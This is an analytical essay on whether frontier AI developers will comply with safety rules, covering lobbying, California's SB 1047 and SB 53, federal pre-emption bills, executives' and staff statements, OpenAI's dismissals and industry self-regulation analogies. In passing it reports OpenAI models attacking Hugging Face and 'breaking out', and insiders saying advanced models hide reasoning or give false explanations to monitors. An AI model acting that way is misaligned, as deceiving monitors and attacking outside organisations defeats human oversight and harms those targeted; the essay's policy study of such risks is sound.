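A developer that finds a safety law too burdensome can lobby legislators to repeal, narrow or replace it instead of breaking it. Lobbying is legal, so the developer doesn't risk a fine. Governments can change rules too, and one that wants to reach superhuman intelligence before another country does may prefer not to enforce its own.

### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

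In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Safety rules for frontier AI are an extreme case, because their cost falls on a handful of companies while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, is spread over everybody. Few voters gain enough from one clause to read the bill, let alone hire a lobbyist.

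Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and shapes it to its own benefit. One benefit he listed was control over the entry of new rivals. A captured rule can therefore be strict, as long as it restricts new rivals more than established firms.

Suppose a law makes Corvane and all its rivals pause for three months. Repeal would free the rivals too, so Corvane would gain no lead, only the $5 billion in sales that the pause would have delayed. A $125 million lobbying campaign would be worth the money if it raised the chance of repeal by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the law bound Corvane alone, repeal would be worth $50 billion, and the threshold would fall to 0.25 percentage points. Corvane therefore has less reason to lobby against a rule that also binds its rivals, but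 secretly breaking that rule while they obey would still be worth $50 billion.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California passed SB 53 after two years of argument over a tougher bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
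|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely | No separate duty |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit, but the developer must publish its risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

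Developers disagreed about SB 1047. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than police their safety plans in advance, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators dropped the agency and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Only a year earlier, it had advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI.

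Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure. OpenAI asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, after legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. How much of the weakening the lobbying caused is unclear, because the bill also had to satisfy Newsom, who had vetoed the previous one.

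In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to toughen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

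These changes would close part of the gap that the July attack exposed. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack very well, but it might not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. OpenAI also gave up little by making the request, since it had already disclosed the attack and was rewriting its safety rules in response. Its rivals would have had to do the same monitoring.

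### Overriding the states

State laws are hard for an industry to control because a company that wins in one state can lose in the next. Pre-emption, in which a single federal law overrides state laws, would solve that problem for the industry. It could also be good policy if it replaced differing state laws with one strong rule.

The first federal attempts to block state AI laws offered no strong rule in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't override state law, so the White House published a framework in March 2026 asking Congress to do so.

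Members of Congress then began to attach safety duties to the override. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, targeted SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft in September combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

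The summer's incidents strengthened the other side. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups sent Senate leaders an open letter asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and that states remain free to go beyond them. By December, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Olson's argument would not have predicted this shift. A large group can sometimes win when a dramatic event makes many people care about the same issue at once, though that attention may not last as long as the lobbying.

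The industry has plenty of money to outlast it. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), began in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework over state laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, the same amount that Corvane's imaginary campaign cost. Federal filings show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic announced the same month that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless there are strong federal ones.

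These sums are tiny next to a valuation of $1.25 trillion but large for a state legislator's campaign. They don't measure how many votes the money changed. The spending is evidence that the industry is divided, which Olson's model of a small group with a shared interest doesn't account for.

### Which bills could stop a model?

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on when it could block them.

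| Proposal | What could stop a model | At what stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Refusal of the approval that every advanced model would need | Release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Failure to meet government standards, an emergency order, or a limit on how fast capabilities may grow | Development, internal use or release |
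| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal court order that the Commerce Department would have to request | Use or release |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how emergency orders would work in the July version. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe on about the same scale as in SB 53. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully ignoring one would be a crime.

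For Corvane, 90 days of fines for one violation would total $900 million, less than 2 percent of the $50 billion it hopes to gain, so the criminal penalty would probably matter more. The order itself would work better than the fine, because it could stop the project before Corvane gained its lead. But the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. By an earlier calculation, a forced stop had to last nine months to deter a breach that regulators had a one-in-four chance of catching. The order could last that long only if the model remained dangerous throughout.

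The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which would cover a system like Anthropic's Model 2. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into building them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

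The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A developer that believed that target was realistic could assume that most of the law would take effect after the race was over. It would also have 18 months to lobby for changes.

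Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits so that AI development never becomes fully self-improving. These limits go beyond anything in FRONTIER and resemble those in the SAFE AI Act. OpenAI's federal blueprint is weaker on this point. It would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

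### Why developers ask for rules

Developers may make such proposals because they want a common rule. In the race models, each company can prefer that everyone slow down but be unwilling to slow down alone, so a company that asks for a law while still racing isn't necessarily hypocritical. Stigler's more cynical explanation is that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

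The current proposals don't fit the cynical explanation well, because rules that exempt newcomers do little to keep them out. Under the July version of FRONTIER, continuous outside assessment would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office presents such thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for small companies that aren't at the frontier. Requiring a licence for every advanced model would do more to keep newcomers out, because they would have to pay for the approval process before they had any sales.

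A third possibility is that a developer wants a weak law to prevent a strong one. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives this some support. In June it published a framework under which the government could block risky models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that the framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one, and that the framework would override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

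The draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately to congressional offices was much softer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that evaluators would certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The court would give no special weight to the judgment of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer. The bill would also override SB 53 and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

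Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. In it, Cimino explains what was missing from the draft better than he explains why the evaluators would have certified themselves. He also said the company would revise the language on state law, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly a floor. That is a real change of position, though it came after a leak and a public outcry.

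A company's private drafts and its response to a clause that would bind its own next model are therefore better evidence of its motives than its essays. A developer that wants a common rule is likely to accept high thresholds that cover its own models, let someone else decide when a model must stop, and support in committee the same text it praises in public. One that wants to burden smaller rivals is likely to push for low thresholds or expensive licences. A company leading the race might welcome a limit on how fast capabilities can grow because the limit would preserve its lead. A request for that limit would be more convincing from a company that is behind, since it would be giving up its chance to catch up.

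The record on these tests is mixed. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of safeguards and is trying out a short version of the waiting period it wants in law. Both actions fit a desire for a common rule, but its October draft fits much less well. OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law while its president, Brockman, helps fund a campaign against state laws. His donations are personal, however, and a supporter of strong federal rules could also make them. The SAFE AI Act should provide clearer evidence, because its limits on growth would apply to the models that both companies are planning now.

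### A government that needs the companies it polices

Even a strong law may do little if the officials in charge don't want to use it. Under the July version of FRONTIER, an outside verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue an order but wouldn't have to. A Secretary who believed that a three-month stop would let China take the lead would face much the same temptation as Corvane. CSIS finds that the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI because it worried that overregulation would slow development. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

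National-security work adds a more immediate conflict of interest. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Once analysts and military planners rely on a model, an order to stop using it disrupts their work as well as the developer's business. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a danger from the government's own use of a model might not justify an order.

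The relationship also gives the government power. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. The government had severely punished a developer within days, without any AI safety law. But the military had six months to phase out Claude, presumably because it couldn't replace the model immediately.

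In that dispute the government used its leverage to make a developer loosen its restrictions. The episode may also help explain the October draft, which Hashim calls the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". A company with that experience has a legitimate reason to want a court hearing before the Commerce Department can act against it, but the hearing would also slow down an official trying to stop a dangerous model.

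The administration has since used its influence for safety too. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also write that SI Force, the White House task force on superhuman AI, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The White House accord carries no penalty, but developers may comply anyway because the government is also a customer and can hurt them in other ways. This pressure can work faster than legislation, but it lasts only as long as the president wants it to.

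A developer that believes it is close to superhuman intelligence might expect its bargaining position to improve. As its models become more capable, its government will want to use them more and may be less willing to switch them off. In the earlier calculation, this lowers the chance of punishment, even if courts work perfectly and the fine is enormous. A second enforcer that doesn't depend on the models in the same way, such as a state attorney general, would make it harder for the developer to count on lenient treatment. A federal law that overrode the states could remove that enforcer.

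## What company leaders and staff say

If a government might hesitate to stop a developer, whether the developer obeys safety rules depends a good deal on its leaders and staff. The heads of several frontier developers have said when they would slow down or stop, and some of their staff have said whether they believe those statements.

### When leaders say they would slow down

Amodei has stated the most explicit condition for stopping alone, without waiting for rivals or a law. In the November essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of catastrophe can still believe that building AI safely is possible, so under this condition Anthropic could carry on at a level of risk that most people would find appalling. Mowshowitz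 argues that Amodei has to believe that careful management can make the risks small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, Amodei may be very reluctant to give up that belief.

Altman has also said that OpenAI would act alone to slow down. In an interview on 11 September, he said he didn't think the company could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He also called a 10 percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Three days later he wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said the company now writes a safety case, an argument that the work will be safe, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Pachocki has similarly promised that OpenAI will hold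 back further scaling if it needs to.

Leaders are more comfortable with slowing down together. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and would seek to coordinate with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. When Fortune asked him why he didn't meet Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan, he replied, "I think that will happen." Eighteen days later their companies signed a joint document, the White House accord, but it set no limit on the speed of development. Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start".

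Some leaders want the law to slow AI development. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination need government support. In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and be able to slow the whole industry (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA is the body Wall Street brokers use to regulate themselves. Altman would also welcome consistent federal requirements. These proposals leave open what each man would do if American law stopped his company while a Chinese developer carried on.

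The leaders of xAI and Meta have committed to less. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) lists Musk among the supporters of Amodei's September plan and quotes Hassabis saying its "direction is correct", although the details need work. Neither endorsement is a promise to stop at any particular point. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, has called for development driven by "responsibility and thoughtfulness", but in a personal capacity.

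### What such statements are worth

Chief executives have much the same reasons to say they support pacing whether or not they intend to slow down. Saying so pleases recruits and regulators and requires no immediate sacrifice. Suppose that 95 percent of sincere chief executives would endorse pacing, and 80 percent of insincere ones would too. An observer who began at even odds should put the chance that a chief executive who endorses pacing is sincere at only 54 percent. If the observer instead began at even odds and saw the chief executive withdraw a valuable product, which 60 percent of sincere ones but only 10 percent of insincere ones would do, the estimate should rise to 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an endorsement that almost anyone would give is such weak evidence of sincerity.

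Musk's record is a reason to be cautious about relying on what leaders say. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, having incorporated xAI earlier that month. A leader can also be sincere and change his mind later, as Corvane does when superhuman intelligence is close.

A statement deserves more weight if it puts the speaker at a disadvantage, includes a specific condition, and lets outsiders check whether the company has kept to it.

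| Statement or action | Cost so far | Definite? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe safe AI possible | None | No | No |
| OpenAI shouldn't push "much further" without safety progress | None by itself | No | No |
| OpenAI writes safety cases before large training runs | Staff time, perhaps delay | Partly | Only if it shows them to someone |
| Anthropic gives evaluators access like an employee's | Staff time, risk to secrets | Yes | Yes, within limits on what they may publish |
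| OpenAI will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes from *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article, which also mentions that OpenAI had suspended training of its most advanced models. Withholding a finished model is a real sacrifice, though its size is hard to judge, and it came after OpenAI's models had attacked other organisations. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. That promise is specific enough that people would notice if he broke it.

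Altman accepts that slowing down will have downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He has not yet faced them. On 29 September, two weeks after he wrote about pacing, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. This wasn't a breach, because he hadn't promised to withhold products, but it illustrates how much freedom a general promise to slow down leaves.

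Amodei's essays show a similar gap between the aim and what one company can do about it. In September he thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic later imposed a six-week delay on itself.

### What staff say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to pace development, so that the option would exist, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* makes the letter sound stronger than it was.

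Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, all signed the letter, so signing wasn't an act of defiance at Anthropic or OpenAI. The personal comments under the letter are more revealing than the signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He was giving only his own opinion, but he was directly predicting how developers, including OpenAI, would behave, and his prediction conflicts with what OpenAI's chief executive said two months later.

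For the Axios article of 24 November, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

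Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they chose to talk and their companies employ thousands, so "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The sources' technical claims may matter more than their opinions of their bosses. They told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give false explanations to the people monitoring them. If so, a developer could sincerely promise to stop when a model proves dangerous, but fail to detect the danger.

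Some sources want companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only limited products based on them. A company that did this would give up revenue but could still use the models to build better ones. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. They warned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and were told that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

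This is better evidence than an anonymous opinion, because the Times saw the messages. However, staff at a large company raise many alarms, and the public heard of this one because the models later broke out. It is also uncertain whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes every report seriously and has already slowed some of its AI development.

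Some OpenAI staff were already raising concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Ordinary pressure to ship a product may explain much of the problem, so it does not prove that belief in imminent superhuman intelligence makes executives careless. But a company that gives way to ordinary pressure is unlikely to do better when it thinks the future is at stake.

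### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator examining the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) is the fullest account of the dispute.

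OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had engaged in a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information, but it didn't publish the details. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking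 concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to punish people who mishandle secrets, because a careless disclosure could help a thief or a rival. But two of the three had worked on the investigation of the company's worst safety failure, and one of those two was the company's technical contact with the outside investigators.

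The effect on other staff may be much the same in either case. An employee who sees three colleagues dismissed without a public explanation can't tell what they are allowed to say, and the safest response is to say less to outsiders. California's whistleblower law wouldn't protect someone who took a warning to METR. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so they are less likely to detect a breach when staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI could have reduced this damage by letting an independent person examine the evidence in confidence and report whether it justified the dismissals.

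### Can staff hold a company to its word?

Employees have power over a company because they can leave, refuse to do the work or disclose what they know. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, which helped bring him back.

The staff had defeated the board, whose job was to restrain the company. They may have thought the board was wrong, since it gave them almost no explanation for firing Altman. But they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion and the firing put that sale in doubt. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could easily threaten to leave.

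A revolt against a safety breach would be harder to organise, though not impossible. Staff would first have to learn of the breach and agree that it was serious, and there might be no rich company waiting to hire them all. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. But that contract was a tiny part of Google's business, whereas a frontier developer would have to give up its main business.

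People who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what many researchers believe. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but he stayed at the company. Someone in that position may reasonably think they can do more good by staying. If the most worried people leave, the company loses those most likely to object to a breach of safety rules. Those who leave may also start a competitor, as Amodei and other former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

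Owning shares in the company makes leaving more expensive for employees. Suppose an engineer at Corvane has shares worth $10 million and would forfeit half of them by resigning today. If Corvane pauses and loses $50 billion of its $1.25 trillion value, her shares fall by $400,000. If she resigns because Corvane refuses to pause, she loses $5 million. Her shares therefore give her a fairly weak reason to oppose a pause, but a reason more than twelve times as strong to stay if the company refuses one. Her resignation would probably not change the company's decision anyway. A stock-market listing could make leaving easier, because employees who have sold enough shares can afford to go.

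OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it.

One employee can disclose a problem alone, so disclosure is probably the strongest check that staff have, but it tends to come late. The two employees' warnings about monitoring became public more than two months after the attack, when they could still embarrass OpenAI but were too late to prevent anything.

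All of these powers could weaken as the companies get closer to superhuman intelligence. A developer whose AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people to agree to break safety rules, and can more easily replace those who refuse.

### What nobody has asked them

Nobody seems to have published a survey of a random sample of frontier developers' staff on how they expect their employer to behave. Surveys of AI researchers have covered the risk of catastrophe, which is a different matter. METR's interviews at Anthropic were mainly about how fast research was going. Mills's sources, the people who signed the July letter and the researchers OpenAI dismissed all chose to speak, so nobody knows how typical they are.

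A useful survey would ask leaders and staff about a specific case. If your company's best model failed a safety test, and a three-month pause would let a rival take the lead, would your company pause? Would it pause if the law required it? Would it tell its evaluators about the failed test? The survey could also ask staff whether they had seen a manager override a safety objection, and what they did about it. With 200 randomly chosen people at one company, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish a worried minority from a majority. An embedded evaluator could draw the sample, keep the answers anonymous, and repeat the survey every few months to see whether confidence fell as the models improved.

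Staff could still be wrong. Most of them never see how executives make their hardest decisions, and the few who do risk the most by answering candidly.

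## Statistical studies of other industries

Frontier developers are too few, and their promises too recent, for anyone to calculate how often they comply. Older industries have hundreds or thousands of plants and decades of records. Researchers have used those records to study whether chemical companies kept a voluntary promise to pollute less, whether nuclear plants became safer once the industry began inspecting them, and how paper mills reacted when a regulator fined one of them.

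### A promise that nobody enforced

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for cutting pollution and assessed their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

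In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type.

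Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. But that test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that the programme slowed it down. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

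Part of the explanation may be adverse selection, which happens when a scheme attracts the firms its organisers least want. Suppose joining costs any company $1 million a year in meetings and paperwork. Membership reassures neighbours and officials, which is worth $5 million a year to a dirty company that fears lawsuits but only $500,000 to a clean one. If nobody checks what members do, the dirty company joins and the clean one stays out. If an inspector made members clean up, and this cost the dirty company $10 million, it would stay out. Membership might then reassure people enough for the clean company to want to join.

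Adverse selection can't be the whole explanation, because companies that already belonged to the association had to adopt Responsible Care or leave. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left. A related problem, moral hazard, could have affected old and new members alike, because a company has less reason to make an effort once membership protects it from criticism.

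The White House accord carries no penalty either, so a signature on it can't help outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one.

### Correcting for who joins

A simple comparison of members and non-members would understate the programme's effect if companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, and overstate it if they joined when they were about to cut pollution anyway.

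Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how likely a company is to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but it shouldn't by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants whose companies face such pressure elsewhere pollute more or less than similar plants whose companies don't, membership is the likely reason.

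In the published study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain because one of the instruments was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme began, and such companies may have differed from others in ways that also affected pollution. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase.

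The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66, or roughly 15 percent if the underlying accident rate was the same. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

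One possible reason a programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, members may have used what they learned about safety and ignored much of the rest. If AI developers behave similarly, they will probably be more reliable about protecting model weights, whose theft would hurt them directly, than about slowing down for everyone's benefit.

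Responsible Care is also only one programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a sharp disagreement between researchers who find voluntary pollution schemes quite effective and others who find them useless or even harmful. When a newspaper asked about Lenox's findings, a chemical industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

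### Why nuclear plants policed each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that owned American nuclear plants feared that another accident could close every plant, and by December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

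*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gained its influence. Its inspectors, some on loan from other plants, assess how well a plant's staff, equipment and managers perform. INPO then grades the plant from one to five. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed all the chief executives each other's grades, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment".

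Plants faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds plants to account. Devanney says in an opinion piece that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect makes plant owners insure one another, so each could have to pay for another's accident.

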